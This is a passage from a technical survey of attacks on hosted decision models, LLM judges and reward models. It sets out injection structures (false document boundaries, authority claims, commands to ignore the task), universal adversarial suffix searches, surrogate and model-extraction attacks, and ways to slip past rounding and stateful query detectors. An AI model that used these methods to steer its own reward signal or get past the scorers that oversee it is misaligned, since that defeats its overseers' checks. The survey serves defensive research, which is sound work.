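Hu and colleagues also simulated a service that acts on any answer with a confidence of at least 0.8 and sends the rest to a person. They used Choice and Score questions that Jev had answered correctly and confidently before the attack. Without an attack, 99.4% of answers stayed above the threshold and none of those was wrong.

Under attack, 58.7% of answers still passed the threshold, and 23.5% of those were wrong. For every 1,000 attacked requests, the service would take 138 wrong actions and 449 correct ones, and people would have to review the other 413. The threshold stops many errors, but an attacker who only wants to overload the reviewers still succeeds.

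This average understates the damage from commands to ignore the task. Of the answers that still passed, 98.1% were wrong, which amounted to about 413 wrong actions per 1,000 requests. Flawed arguments led to about 272 per 1,000.

A threshold of 0.99 would cut the average to about 30 wrong actions per 1,000 requests, but the service would then settle only 37.7% of attacked requests by itself. These figures may also be too favourable to the service, because the search stopped soon after an answer became wrong and did not try to raise the confidence score of the wrong answer. An attacker who knew about the threshold could keep searching until the score passed it.

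### A second test, on four hosted models

In *JevBreak*, Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026) set the harder goal of forcing each wrong answer in turn, so a question with six options required five separate attacks. The attacker could only add text to the end of one field, such as a complaint or a contract clause. They used 240 records from Decision Bench, a public benchmark built from real data, for a total of 990 pairs of a record and a wrong answer.

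The added text has up to four parts: a false document boundary, a claim of authority, a statement of the wrong answer, and an instruction to return it. A language model writes several versions of each part to suit the record. The search adds one part at a time and keeps the five best combinations. It then rewrites the useful parts, removes those that contribute nothing, and stops after at most 256 calls.

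Rounded probabilities make the search harder because the displayed probability of an unlikely answer can stay the same while the true value rises. When this happens, the attacker instead tries edits that lower the leading answer's probability or spread the probability more evenly. The attacker returns to raising the chosen answer's probability once it becomes visible.

Four of the seven models tested were hosted services, including Cloudflare's Clef. The second column of figures gives the share of attacks that produced the wrong answer the attacker chose, and the third gives the share of records on which the attacker could obtain every wrong answer. Both columns cover only records that the model answered correctly before the attack.

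| Service | Accuracy before attack | Chosen wrong answer | Every wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jev 1.14 | 99.2% | 31.6% | 20.2% |
| Jev 1.13 | 98.3% | 36.6% | 21.9% |
| Cloudflare Clef | 95.4% | 69.1% | 37.6% |
| OpenAI Decisions API | 95.0% | 88.2% | 77.2% |

Clef and OpenAI's service were almost equally accurate before the attack but differed by 19 points during it. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how a service will perform under attack.

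The upgrade from Jev 1.13 to 1.14 helped only slightly. It stopped 107 attacks that had worked on the older version, but another 57 worked only on the newer one.

Birur and colleagues also attacked GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's usual chat interface, where it replied with the letter of an option. The attacks succeeded 76.5% of the time, and 59.9% of the time when the model reasoned at length first. The chat and typed decision interfaces differ in their prompts and in the feedback they give an attacker, so the cause of the gap in their success rates is unclear.

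The attacks on Jev 1.13 succeeded only 36.6% of the time, whereas planted commands in JevAdvBench flipped 92.0% of the same version's decisions. The rate was lower because many of the wrong answers were implausible, the attacker had less choice about where to put the text, and the tasks were different. Success depended heavily on the task. Jev gave the chosen wrong answer in only 3% to 9% of attacks when it had to route a complaint, name its subject or classify a contract clause. When the task was to infer from a bug report which file a repair had changed, at least 83% of attacks succeeded against every model.

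In the bug reports, a sentence that names a plausible file adds apparent evidence, and a careful person might believe it too. This is a weakness in the study, because Birur and colleagues assume that the correct answer stays the same as the original evidence is still there. A review like the one in JevAdvBench might have rejected some of these attacks.

The confidence threshold protected Jev better in this test. With a threshold of 0.85, the attacker could turn fewer than 5% of Jev's confident decisions into wrong answers that still passed the threshold, compared with about 20% for OpenAI's service. Here too, the search stopped once the answer changed and did not try to raise the new answer's probability. Even failed attacks often lowered confidence enough to send the decision to a person.

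### How far the results apply to reward models

No one appears to have published a comparable attack on a hosted scalar reward model. The closest evidence comes from laboratory tests of open reward models and from decision models that do the same job. Li, Miao and colleagues compared Jev with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of the two reward models that TOMPA's gibberish fooled.

| Test | Jev 1.13 | Skywork reward model |
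| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary preferences (RewardBench) | 92.5% | 94.0% |
| Difficult questions of correctness (JudgeBench) | 78.6% | 71.1% |
| Best of four responses (RewardBench 2) | 73.0% | 79.0% |
| Worse response written more elaborately (RM-Bench) | 76.6% | 70.6% |

Jev and GPT-6 perform similarly on ordinary preferences, and elaborate writing misleads both. When the worse response was the more elaborate one, Jev's score on RM-Bench fell by 8.8 points and GPT-6's by 1.7. An attacker who improves only the style of a bad answer therefore has a reasonable chance of fooling either kind of scorer.

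The 92.0% success rate for planted commands is probably weak evidence about reward models. Jev, like an LLM judge, receives instructions along with the attacker's text, whereas a scalar reward model has no instructions to override. False claims and flawed arguments might work better on reward models because they can make a bad response look correct, but JevAdvBench does not test this.

Resistance to such text varies too much, even among decision models, for one model to represent the others. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 14 of them as judges of paired responses. When a fixed note to the evaluator was added to the worse response, Jev 1.14 reversed 23.3% of its correct verdicts. Across the 14 models, the rate ranged from zero to 49.0%. The rate fell for most of the vulnerable models when they answered a checklist about each response separately. Reward models also score responses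 separately, which is another reason to expect such notes to be less effective against them.

Small wording changes seem to show the opposite pattern, but the results don't establish that Jev is more robust. Synonyms flipped 9.1% of Jev's decisions, while the word swaps by Tamber and colleagues succeeded in 93.7% of cases on an 8B Skywork model. The attack on Jev was limited to 256 queries per question, while the attack on the reward model scored an average of about 30,000 candidates per response. Some of the successes on the reward model may also be responses that really improved, whereas the review cut the apparent success rate for synonyms on Jev by about two-thirds.

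The search method should carry over to reward models more easily than the success rates. It needs only a number that responds to small edits, and a raw reward score provides one without Jev's rounding to two decimals. A provider could run the test on its own reward model by taking pairs that raters have already ordered, editing the rejected response with the same loop of 24 proposals, and using the reward score in place of Jev's probabilities. People would then need to check whether each winning edit had made the response better.

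## Query budgets, reuse and transfer

The searches by Hu and colleagues and Birur and colleagues allow between 64 and 1,024 queries per attack. Jev answers in about 0.3 seconds, so an attacker can send many more. *FlipJev* describes a search designed for this speed. It uses a simple program to rearrange words, because a language model would take longer to write an edit than Jev takes to score it.

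### Searching for a short suffix

The attacker appends up to 32 tokens to a document and tries to turn Jev's correct "yes" into a "no". The question stays the same. The search starts from a short seed text and repeats four steps:

1. It makes 64 new suffixes from the best 16 found so far. Each gets one to three random edits, which replace, insert, delete, swap or copy words, add a random string, or combine two suffixes.
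2. The attacker sends Jev the document once with each new suffix attached.
3. The search ranks old and new suffixes together and keeps the best 16. Those that flip the answer come first. Within each group, a higher probability of "no" ranks higher, with a small penalty for length.
4. If the best suffix flips the answer, the attacker sends it three more times, and at least two of those replies must also be "no". The search then deletes words the flip doesn't need and stops.

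The suffix words come from a list of about 110, mostly punctuation and general terms about questions, answers and labels. For each task, the researchers removed words that name the subject. For example, a suffix for the question "Is this news text about sports?" cannot mention teams or games, so it cannot change the correct answer. This rule is more dependable than a review by language models, but it works only for questions about what a text contains. The researchers reported results for a set of film reviews separately, because added words can change a review's sentiment.

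The researchers attacked 180 documents, 20 from each of nine datasets. Jev had classified every document correctly with a probability of at least 0.8. With up to 2,000 queries per document, the search flipped 58 of the 180 answers, or 32%. The success rate ranged from 5% for encyclopaedia entries and full scientific papers to 65% for one-sentence questions. When the researchers retested the 58 successful attacks with ten new queries each, 50 of them flipped the answer in at least six of the ten.

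Successful searches took a median of 1,380 queries. New flips were still appearing when the budget ran out, so a larger budget would probably raise the success rate. It would also be practical, since 2,000 queries took about two minutes with six to eight parallel requests.

The search depended on Jev's replies. In a small comparison on three emails, random edits without feedback never raised the probability of "no" above 0.07 in 1,500 queries. The full search flipped one email and reached 0.48 on the other two. A simpler search that kept only the best suffix also flipped one email, so this test cannot show how much the pool of 16 helps.

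### One suffix for many documents

A universal suffix is one short text that changes the scorer's answer on many inputs. To find one, the researchers ran the same search but scored each suffix by its average effect on ten training documents. They capped the search at 5,000 suffixes per dataset, or at most 50,000 queries.

They then attached the finished suffixes, one per dataset, to documents not used in the search. This flipped 114 of 264 documents (43%), with rates ranging from 10% for news texts and paper abstracts to 67% for patents. None flipped without a suffix or with a neutral note in its place.

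A universal suffix did better than suffixes made for individual documents, partly because the universal searches used about 37,000 queries each on average, compared with at most 2,000 for a single document. Averaging over ten documents also makes a lucky reply less likely to mislead the search.

Reuse lowers the cost of each flip. If a search takes S queries and the attacker applies the suffix to N documents, flipping a share p of them, each flip costs

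S / (pN)

queries. With S = 37,000 and p = 0.43, this is about 860 queries per flip for 100 documents and 9 for 10,000. The searches on single documents used roughly 5,600 queries per flip once the failed searches are included, so a universal suffix becomes cheaper after about 16 documents. None of its queries involves the document under attack. That matters to someone who can submit a text to an application only once, although they must accept that a single submission may fail.

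The suffixes also worked on other tasks, with an average success rate of 18%. The researchers tested each of the nine suffixes on 20 documents from each of the other eight datasets, which have their own questions. One suffix, found on full scientific papers with a question about computer science, flipped the answer for 90% to 100% of documents in five other tasks, including whether a news text was about sports and whether a patent was about chemistry or metallurgy.

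This suffix accounts for much of the 18% average. The 64 combinations with the other eight suffixes average about 13% at most. But an attacker can test several suffixes on their own account and use only the best one, so the 90% to 100% result better reflects the danger.

A suffix's success on its original task poorly predicted how well it would transfer. The best suffix flipped only 50% of unseen papers in its own dataset. The evidence is mixed on whether short documents are easier to flip. The papers average about 2,800 tokens, compared with 50 to 283 for documents in the five other tasks, so their length may have made them harder to flip. But six suffixes found on long emails flipped 74% of other long emails and only 12% of short, easy ones.

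A suffix's success also depends on the form of the question. On encyclopaedia entries and patents, suffixes found with a yes/no question flipped 72% of yes/no answers, but none when the same question listed "yes" and "no" as options. Suffixes found with the list format flipped 37% of list answers and 3% of yes/no answers. An attacker who searches with the wrong question type may therefore find a suffix that fails in the real application.

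The study covers only attempts to turn a "yes" into a "no" on one version of Jev, 1.13. Universal suffixes also flipped 3% and 30% of unseen cases on two benchmarks for judging whether an AI agent acted safely. Those suffixes included false statements from a supposed reviewer, which seem to add evidence, so it is less clear that they leave the correct answer unchanged than it is for the suffixes used on questions about a text's subject.

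### Why stock commands failed and planted commands worked

Before running its search, FlipJev tested common prompt injections on emails, including plain commands to give a certain answer, commands to ignore earlier instructions, and forged replies in Jev's format. No correct answer changed in 10,240 paired tests. Yet planted commands in JevAdvBench flipped 92.0% of correct decisions by the same version of Jev. The results are compatible because the studies used different questions and edits, and only JevAdvBench adapted its commands to Jev's replies.

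All 10,240 tests are about whether an email mentions a machine-learning course, which a reader can check by looking for the mention. They are also less varied than the total suggests, because each injected email is counted four times, once for each version of the question. In *FlipJev*'s other 11 datasets, five stock injections caused no flips in 1,620 further tests, but these tests used only cases that Jev had judged confidently. The JevAdvBench questions are much more varied, and a question qualifies if Jev answers it correctly, even without confidence.

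The FlipJev injections were fixed templates, whereas in JevAdvBench a language model writes 30 to 180 words tailored to each question. It can put this text at the start, middle or end of a relevant field, or in a separate note. The text may include false claims and invented changes to the grading criteria, so "planted command" is a loose description. Tailoring helps even without search, since the first proposal worked about a quarter of the time.

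Search accounts for most of the remaining difference. After search, the three JevAdvBench methods that plant commands succeeded 76.6% of the time overall, though this rate is not exactly comparable with the one for first proposals, which comes from a smaller sample with a different mix of methods. Adaptation also helped on the FlipJev email task, where 11 of 28 suffix searches succeeded although every stock injection had failed.

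Commands also seem to be a poor starting point. Birur and colleagues compared fixed one-sentence templates and found that a claim that someone had already made the decision worked up to 57 times as often as an explicit command. In the FlipJev email searches, starting from such a claim succeeded in four of eight attempts, compared with one of eight when starting from a command. A claim alone may still have little effect, since adding a fixed one to emails changed Jev's average probability for the correct answer by less than 0.004.

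Stricter rules for edits also tend to lower success rates. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (2026) presents LEVER, an attack limited to comments that add no facts. Its search, guided by Jev's probabilities, flipped 34.7% of correct decisions, compared with 77.2% for the flawed arguments in JevAdvBench. The questions differ too, so the rule may explain only part of the gap.

Running the JevAdvBench search on the FlipJev emails would help separate these causes, but neither study did this. The 10,240 failures show that stock commands don't work against Jev on simple reading questions, but they are not evidence that it can resist text written for a particular question and improved using its replies.

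### Transfer between models

The FlipJev suffixes were reused on other tasks but always on the same model. Hu and colleagues took the edits they had made against Jev and tested them on eight open decision models, with no further search. The edits flipped 34.0% to 51.7% of these models' correct decisions, compared with 46.3% of Jev's.

The type of edit made a large difference. Irrelevant background, opinions and flawed arguments together flipped 54.4% to 90.9% of decisions, depending on the model, and worked better on five of the eight models than on Jev. Character changes flipped 24.1% of Jev's decisions but 6.7% to 12.7% of the open models'. They had also needed the most queries to Jev, with a median of 578 per successful search. Character changes may exploit details of how one model processes text, whereas a plausible bad argument can mislead many models.

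The experiment does not show how much the search on Jev contributed to these results, because Hu and colleagues did not report how well the generator's first proposals worked on the open models. Some of the arguments might have fooled those models without any search, but a separate search on each model would probably have found more flips.

They also found that an edit made for a benchmark question could change the decision of a deployed filter that queries Jev with a different question.

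Answers restyled by BITE, the bandit attack on LLM judges, transferred less well. When Yang and colleagues took answers that had gained points from one judge and had the other judges score them, most of the gains did not carry over. DeepSeek-R1 was the easiest judge to fool with answers made for another. Qwen3-235B was hard to fool this way, but answers made for it transferred relatively well to other judges. Yang and colleagues suggest that other models learned Qwen's preferences by training on its output, but they did not test this.

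Judges favor different styles, as the earlier regression on special characters showed, so a restyled answer could plausibly score higher with only some of them. But luck may also make transfer look worse. The test includes only attacks that had succeeded on the first judge, so that judge's success rate is 100% by definition. If some of those successes were lucky scores, they would often fail if the same judge scored them again. Kaneko's reworded abstracts, chosen by averaging eight scores, did transfer to other reviewers.

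### Surrogates and copied scorers

An attacker can also search on a surrogate, a model they control and attack in place of the target. They can query the surrogate without limit and can use its gradients, while the target's provider sees only the finished text.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Risks of Jev*, used the open model Qwen1.5-7B-Chat as a surrogate to make universal suffixes. They attached each candidate to M = 500 texts from Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions, and looked for the suffix with the lowest value of

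−(1/M) × the sum over i = 1, …, M of log pᵢ + λF

Here pᵢ is the surrogate's probability for the attacker's chosen answer to text i, F measures how unnatural the suffix is, and λ is the weight of that penalty. A language model proposed four candidates in each of six rounds. Wang and colleagues then tried the final suffix on Jev, which had supplied no feedback during the search.

They conclude that manipulated inputs can steer Jev towards an attacker's chosen answer. However, *FlipJev* points out that their suffix states a new request from the user, which changes the meaning of the input. If a message about a software fault ends with a request to cancel a subscription, "yes" may be the right answer to whether the customer wants to cancel, so the attack's success would not show that Jev made a mistake.

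A surrogate should be more useful if it imitates the target. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) defines model extraction as cloning a deployed model by querying it repeatedly and observing its outputs. To copy a reward model, an attacker could collect prompts and responses, score each response with the target, and train another model to predict the scores. If the service only returns which of two responses is better, the attacker can use those comparisons in place of human choices in the usual Bradley-Terry training.

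The attacker can then search on the copy and submit only the best results to the target. *Inference Attacks* (2024) reports that attacks developed on an extracted copy can also work on the target and are generally harder to detect. *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025) describes model leeching, a method whose last stage tests attacks on the local copy. It also reports that researchers imitated translation services from Google, Bing and Systran.

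Wang and colleagues also trained models on Jev's answers to reproduce its ability to make decisions. No one appears to have published a study of copying a hosted scalar reward model from its scores.

The closest laboratory evidence comes from the over-optimisation experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, whose proxies were in effect copies of the "gold" reward model. A proxy's score kept rising after the gold model's score had started to fall. An attacker who relies on a copy should expect the same problem and would need to check promising texts against the real service from time to time. The attacker could also use the new scores to retrain the copy.

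A copy of a scorer can match it on ordinary text without sharing its mistakes. Adv-RM depends on such differences between reward models. Copying a scorer's normal behaviour may therefore be much easier than copying the weaknesses an attacker wants to exploit.

### What the query counts include

Some published query counts cover one successful attack, while others cover creating a text or model that the attacker can reuse many times.

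| Attack | Queries to the target | What the count covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BITE | 25 rounds | One answer; comparing two answers takes two queries per round, one for each order |
| JevAdvBench, arguments and most planted commands | Median 24, limit 96 | One successful search |
| JevAdvBench, synonyms | Median 109, limit 256 | One successful search |
| JevAdvBench, character changes | Median 578, limit 1,024 | One successful search |
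| JevBreak | Median 17 to 72 by model, limit 256 | One successful search for one chosen wrong answer |
| FlipJev, single document | Median 1,380, limit 2,000 | One successful search |
| FlipJev, universal suffix | About 20,000 to 50,000 | One suffix; new documents need no search |
| Word swaps on an 8B reward model | About 30,000 on average | One response, with failures counted at the full budget |
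| TOMPA | About 80,000 per training pass | Training one attacking model; new prompts need no search |
| Square Attack on images | 31 to 197 on average | One successful attack on one image |
| NES on images | 1,735 on average, limit 10,000 | One successful attack on one image |

JevAdvBench's median of 24 queries mostly reflects its batch size. The search sends all 24 proposals in a round before deciding whether to stop, so a success on the third proposal usually counts as 24 queries. An attacker who stopped at the first wrong answer would need fewer.

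Medians over successful searches also exclude the queries used in failed ones. Character changes used 633,022 of the benchmark's 1,014,306 search queries but flipped relatively few answers. I estimate from the published success rates that they needed roughly 4,800 queries per flip that passed review, about eight times the median. The other 11 methods together needed about 170 queries per flip.

Preparation can also use queries that a reported budget leaves out. The FlipJev searches on the nine datasets all started from a seed text that had done well in earlier searches on emails. The limit of 2,000 queries per document does not include the 47,183 queries used in those earlier searches. The seed flipped none of the unseen documents by itself, but it gave the search a useful starting point.

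The full cost of TOMPA is unknown, because Zhang and colleagues do not report the number of training passes.

These query counts exclude the work of producing the edits. JevAdvBench needs few queries partly because a language model writes its proposals, while FlipJev uses edits that take little work to produce but many more queries. The image attacks need few queries because they can alter thousands of pixels at once without changing the correct label.

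### Prices and speed

At TypeSafe's price of $0.042 per million input tokens, 2,000 queries of 1,000 tokens each cost about 8 cents in total. With queries of the same length, all the searches in JevAdvBench would have cost about $43, not counting the model that wrote the edits.

The assumed length is realistic. The FlipJev email searches cost $2.48 for 47,183 queries, which implies about 1,250 tokens per query at that price. Each request was longer than the email alone because it included four questions. The nine universal searches cost about $27, or $3 per suffix, and the whole project cost about $136.

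A general language model costs much more to use as a judge. According to Wang and colleagues, an earlier study found that Jev's API cost was 0.36% of GPT-6's on the same judging work, so GPT-6 cost about 278 times as much. The table applies that ratio to searches of different sizes, again at 1,000 tokens per query.

| Search | Queries | Cost on Jev | Estimated cost on GPT-6 | Time at one query per second |
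| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One JevAdvBench round | 24 | $0.001 | $0.28 | 24 seconds |
| One FlipJev document, full budget | 2,000 | $0.08 | $23 | 33 minutes |
| One universal suffix, full budget | 50,000 | $2.10 | $583 | 14 hours |
| All JevAdvBench searches | 1,014,306 | $43 | $11,800 | 12 days |

The GPT-6 figures are rough because the cost of a judgment depends on how much the judge writes before its verdict. Even so, the higher price would do little to deter an attacker who needs only 24 queries. It would matter more for a universal suffix, but an attacker who expects to reuse the suffix thousands of times might still pay $583.

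The cost of attacking a scalar reward model depends on whether the attacker can get the weights. An attack on a downloaded model requires only computing time. If a closed service charged Jev's price, one pass of TOMPA's training would cost about $7 for responses of 2,048 tokens, plus the charge for the prompts. At the same price, collecting 10,000 scores to train a copy would cost about 42 cents if each input had 1,000 tokens, but it is unclear whether 10,000 scores would be enough.

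An attack's speed depends on the provider's rate limits. FlipJev queried Jev through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and received about 65,000 replies per hour. At that rate, a universal search with the full budget takes about 46 minutes and all the JevAdvBench searches take about 16 hours. At one query per second, the universal search would take 14 hours, but a single JevAdvBench round would finish in under half a minute.

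## Limiting what scores reveal and detecting repeated probing

An attacker's search works only if the scorer's replies show which edits helped. A provider can make the replies less informative, watch for customers who send many versions of one text, or limit how many queries each customer can send. Researchers have tested most of these defences on image classifiers and very few on services that score text.

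### Rounding and withholding scores

Suppose a reward model gives a text 2.42 and the service rounds to one decimal, displaying 2.4. Each small edit raises or lowers the true score by 0.02 with equal probability, and the effects add up. No single edit changes the displayed score, so the attacker makes ten edits at once. In 38% of such bundles, at least six edits help, which raises the true score to 2.46 or more and the displayed score to 2.5 or higher. From 2.46, the true score must rise by at least 0.09 before the displayed score rises again. About 5% of bundles achieve this, so finding one takes about 18 queries and raises the true score by at least 0.12. With exact scores, the attacker would gain 0.12 from single edits in about 12 queries.

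Rounding hinders an attacker far more when helpful edits are rare. If only one edit in ten helps and the rest lower the score by 0.02, an attacker who sees exact scores still finds a helpful edit every ten queries on average, but only about one bundle of edits in 6,800 raises the score from 2.42 to 2.46. An attacker who sees only rounded scores then needs single edits with large effects, such as adding a paragraph. The planted commands in JevAdvBench are edits of this kind.

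Jev's rounding of scores to two decimals did not stop the JevBreak search, but the success rate was often lower when the starting scores gave the attacker little information. Birur and colleagues separated out the cases in which the chosen wrong answer started below 0.01 and another answer started at 0.99 or higher. On Jev 1.13, the attack succeeded in 26% of these cases and 62% of the others. On OpenAI's service, the rates were about the same (88% and 89%).

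The missing signal may not explain the whole drop, because these are also the decisions the model was most certain about. Cloudflare's Clef returns four decimals, so rounding hides much less, yet its rate also fell, from 70% to 47%.

A provider can go further and return only a label or a preference. A preference is still enough to guide random search, but a label is less useful to an attacker because it stays the same until the decision changes. Label-only attacks on images often need up to tens of thousands of similar queries, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026).

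If a service's answers vary from call to call, an attacker can also estimate the missing probabilities by repeating each query. Birur and colleagues attacked GPT-6 Luna's chat interface, which returns no probabilities, by asking each question nine times and using the share of each answer as its probability. Each success cost at least $0.0478, about seven times the $0.0067 it cost through the Decisions API. They did not run a search that used only single labels, so they did not measure how much the probabilities help an attacker.

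Both measures also make the service less useful to customers. If the service rounds scores to one decimal place, a customer choosing between drafts that score 2.36 and 2.44 sees a tie. A customer who does not receive probabilities cannot tell which decisions are uncertain enough to send to a person for review.

### Noise and misleading scores

An attacker can average out random noise in a score by sending the same text repeatedly. A provider can prevent this by always adding the same noise to a given text's score, but an extra space in the text would change the noise, so the attacker could still average over many such trivial variants.

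Javeri and colleagues compared several defences on image classifiers, allowing each attack 1,000 queries per image. Two of the defences add noise, one to the image and one to the model's class scores. Random scaling multiplies all the class scores by the same random factor between 0.5 and 10, which changes the model's confidence but not the ranking of the classes. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) adjusts the returned scores so that small changes that help the attack often appear to hurt it. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The last row is the researchers' own method, Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD).

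| Defence | Square Attack, limited change per pixel | Bandit attack, limited total change | BruSLe attack, few pixels changed | Accuracy lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.4% | 82.7% | 79.8% | – |
| Noise on the image | 80.5% | 11.6% | 82.9% | 1% |
| Noise on the class scores | 64.1% | 12.5% | 68.6% | 0.6% |
| Random scaling | 47.3% | 4.2% | 51.8% | 0% |
| AAA | 43.4% | 3.3% | 66.8% | 0.1% |
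| GCD | 30.7% | 0.9% | 38.6% | 0% |

### How the Gradient Confusion Defense works

GCD contains no randomness. It leaves the classifier unchanged and alters the list of probabilities before the service returns it. Call the true list ŷ and the returned list ỹ. The attacker wants to lower f, the gap between the two highest probabilities in ŷ, but can calculate only f̃, the same gap in ỹ. The defence looks for the ỹ that solves

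minimise ⟨∇f, ∇f̃⟩ subject to Σ|ŷₖ − ỹₖ| ≤ ξ

where both gradients are taken with respect to the input and ỹ must be a valid list of probabilities. The inner product ⟨∇f, ∇f̃⟩ is positive if the visible gradient leads the attacker roughly the right way, zero if the two gradients are at right angles, and negative if the visible one leads the wrong way. The constant ξ limits the distortion.

The problem is circular, because ∇f̃ depends on what the defence would return for neighbouring inputs. Javeri and colleagues therefore approximate it in four steps:

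1. Compute the Jacobian J, which records how each of the model's class scores z changes with each part of the input.
2. Calculate the target direction g\* = −JᵀJ∇f, with ∇f now taken with respect to z. If the gradient of the returned gap pointed this way, it would lead the attacker away from the goal.
3. Choose the ỹ that brings the gradient of the returned gap as close as possible to g\* within the limit ξ.
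4. Rescale ỹ to add up to one. If a different answer now has the highest probability, swap its probability with that of the original top answer.

The last step guarantees that the label never changes, so the defence loses no accuracy. The approximation is harder to justify, because it assumes that the altered scores change with the input much as the original ones do, while the defence is designed to make them change differently. Javeri and colleagues rely on experiments to show that the approximation works anyway.

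With ξ set to 0.5, the defence can distort the output heavily, for example by turning probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 into 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. On 1,000 images from ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, the measured distortion averaged 0.58 and reached 1.25. Both exceed the nominal limit, perhaps because the fourth step comes after the optimisation. The other defences averaged between 0.11 and 0.33.

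### How well it held up

GCD had a smaller lead on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. On the classifier ResNet-50, the sign attack, which estimates only whether each part of the gradient is positive or negative, succeeded on 20.2% of images against GCD and 21.4% against random scaling. On ViT-B/16, a transformer, GCD cut the success rate of Square Attack from 97.9% to 33.8%, but AAA cut it to 26.7% and beat GCD on three of the five attacks. The ViT-B/16 results are more relevant here because most current text scorers are also transformers.

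The theory supports the defence less strongly than the experiments do. One theorem gives an upper bound on how far a gradient-estimating attacker remains from success after a given number of steps. GCD loosens that bound, but a looser upper bound does not prove that the attack takes longer.

Another theorem applies to random search with very small steps. The chance that the attacker misjudges whether a step helped is at least θ/π, where θ is the angle between the true and visible gradients. On ten CIFAR-10 images, θ averaged 25 to 28 degrees, which implies errors on about 15% of steps. An attacker moving at 27 degrees from the true gradient would still make 89% of the possible progress, so the angle alone probably does not explain such large drops in success.

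Javeri and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks on ViT-B/16. One averaged ten replies to each query, and the other, called Pendulum, reversed direction when progress stalled. The more successful of the two worked on 30.1% of images with GCD, 36.2% with random scaling and 40.5% with AAA. Averaging is a poor test of GCD, though, because all ten replies are identical.

An attacker who knows about GCD can do better by ignoring the probabilities. Because GCD never changes the top answer, a label-only attack receives the same replies it would get without the defence. GCD therefore cannot force an attacker to use more queries than the best label-only attack needs. It also adds about 15% to the time the model takes to produce each answer.

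### Why a reward model cannot use it directly

GCD can distort the probabilities because many customers of an image classifier use only the label, which GCD leaves unchanged. A reward model returns a single number and no label, so distorting that number changes the only output the customer can use.

Customers also depend on the differences between scores. If the service shifts each score by up to 0.25, a true gap of 1.5 points may appear as anything from 1.0 to 2.0. The implied chance that a rater prefers the better response could then be anywhere from 73% to 88%, instead of 82%. If the true gap is 0.3, the shift can reverse the ranking. A customer who trains a model on these scores would follow the same false slopes as an attacker and end up with a worse model.

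A provider could instead preserve the order of any two responses whose true scores differ by more than some margin, and distort only smaller differences. An attacker would then look for edits that raise the true score by more than the margin, much as they would if scores were rounded.

GCD is a closer fit for typed decision models because they have a top answer. But customers buy these models for the probabilities, and if the threshold for human review were 0.7, a drop from 0.80 to 0.55 would send a case to review. GCD's gradient calculation also assumes small changes to the input, and replacing a word is a large change, so the defence might mislead a text search less than it misleads an image attack. No one appears to have tested GCD on a text scorer.

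### Looking for near-duplicate queries

A provider can also try to detect attacks from the pattern of queries, without changing the scores it returns. This is called stateful detection. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed it for image classifiers and argued that defenders had studied only methods that judge each query separately. Its system compared each image with its 50 nearest neighbours among the same account's earlier queries and banned the account if their average distance from it was too small.

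The best-known successor is Blacklight, which Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, designed to work across accounts. It handles each image as follows:

1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that most tiny changes disappear.
2. It divides the image into short segments and turns each into a hash, a code that does not reveal the original pixels.
3. It keeps a small selection of the hashes as the image's fingerprint.
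4. It compares the fingerprint with those of all recent queries from all accounts, and rejects the query if the overlap with any of them is too large.

Blacklight detects repeated probing by comparing image hashes, because slightly different versions of an image share most of their hashes while unrelated images share almost none. Li and colleagues tested it against five attacks. It caught four within two to six queries and the fifth within 40 on average. When it rejected every query it caught, no attack succeeded. It deletes old hashes every day or two to save storage.

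Li and colleagues left text to future work, but the same idea applies to it. A 200-word answer contains 196 overlapping runs of five words. Changing one word alters at most five of them, so the two versions share about 97% of their runs. A search that appends 2,000 different suffixes to one document would be just as easy to detect. But changing every fifth word or paraphrasing thoroughly leaves no run intact.

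An attacker looking for a universal suffix could avoid repeating documents by testing each candidate on a new one. The scores would be noisier, but the queries would resemble one another only in their suffixes. The published *FlipJev* search reuses ten documents, so no one has measured how much the added noise would hinder the search.

### Searching just outside the detector's range

An attacker can learn from a rejection that a query was too similar to an earlier one. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that uses this information. The attack first tries changes of different sizes and uses the rejections to find the smallest size that the service usually accepts. It then runs an ordinary search with changes of that size, drawing another whenever the service rejects one.

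The gradient-estimating NES attack's success rate against Blacklight on ImageNet rose from 0% to 100%, with an average of 10,551 queries. On CIFAR-10, the attack reached 99% with 1,540 queries, compared with about 900 on an undefended model. Feng and colleagues tested four detection systems, and at least one attack succeeded against each at least 99% of the time. At the prices of commercial image services, the extra queries cost from under $1 to about $18 per attack.

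When Feng and colleagues made Blacklight also reject images that were less similar to earlier queries, its false-positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, formally study the trade-off between detection and false positives and derive upper bounds on how much such systems can detect.

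Even a false-alarm rate of 0.2% can be too high on a busy service. If honest customers send a million queries a day and an attacker sends 2,000, the detector raises about 2,000 false alarms a day. About half of its alarms are then wrong, even if it catches every query from the attacker.

Feng and colleagues also ran a small test on text. TextFooler, an attack that replaces important words with synonyms, fooled a film-review classifier on all 100 reviews without a defense and on none with a text version of Blacklight in place. An adapted attack, which inserted and removed words and spaces until the queries were different enough to avoid detection, succeeded on 78% and changed an average of 20% of the words. The result is preliminary, and Feng and colleagues do not report whether the edited reviews kept their meaning.

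A provider could record suspicious queries without rejecting them and review the account later. This would give the attacker no sign of detection to adapt to, but a two-minute search would be over before anyone looked. Answering suspicious queries at random is riskier because, as Feng and colleagues point out, an attacker could get a wrong answer simply by sending the same input twice.

### Adding the scores to the pattern

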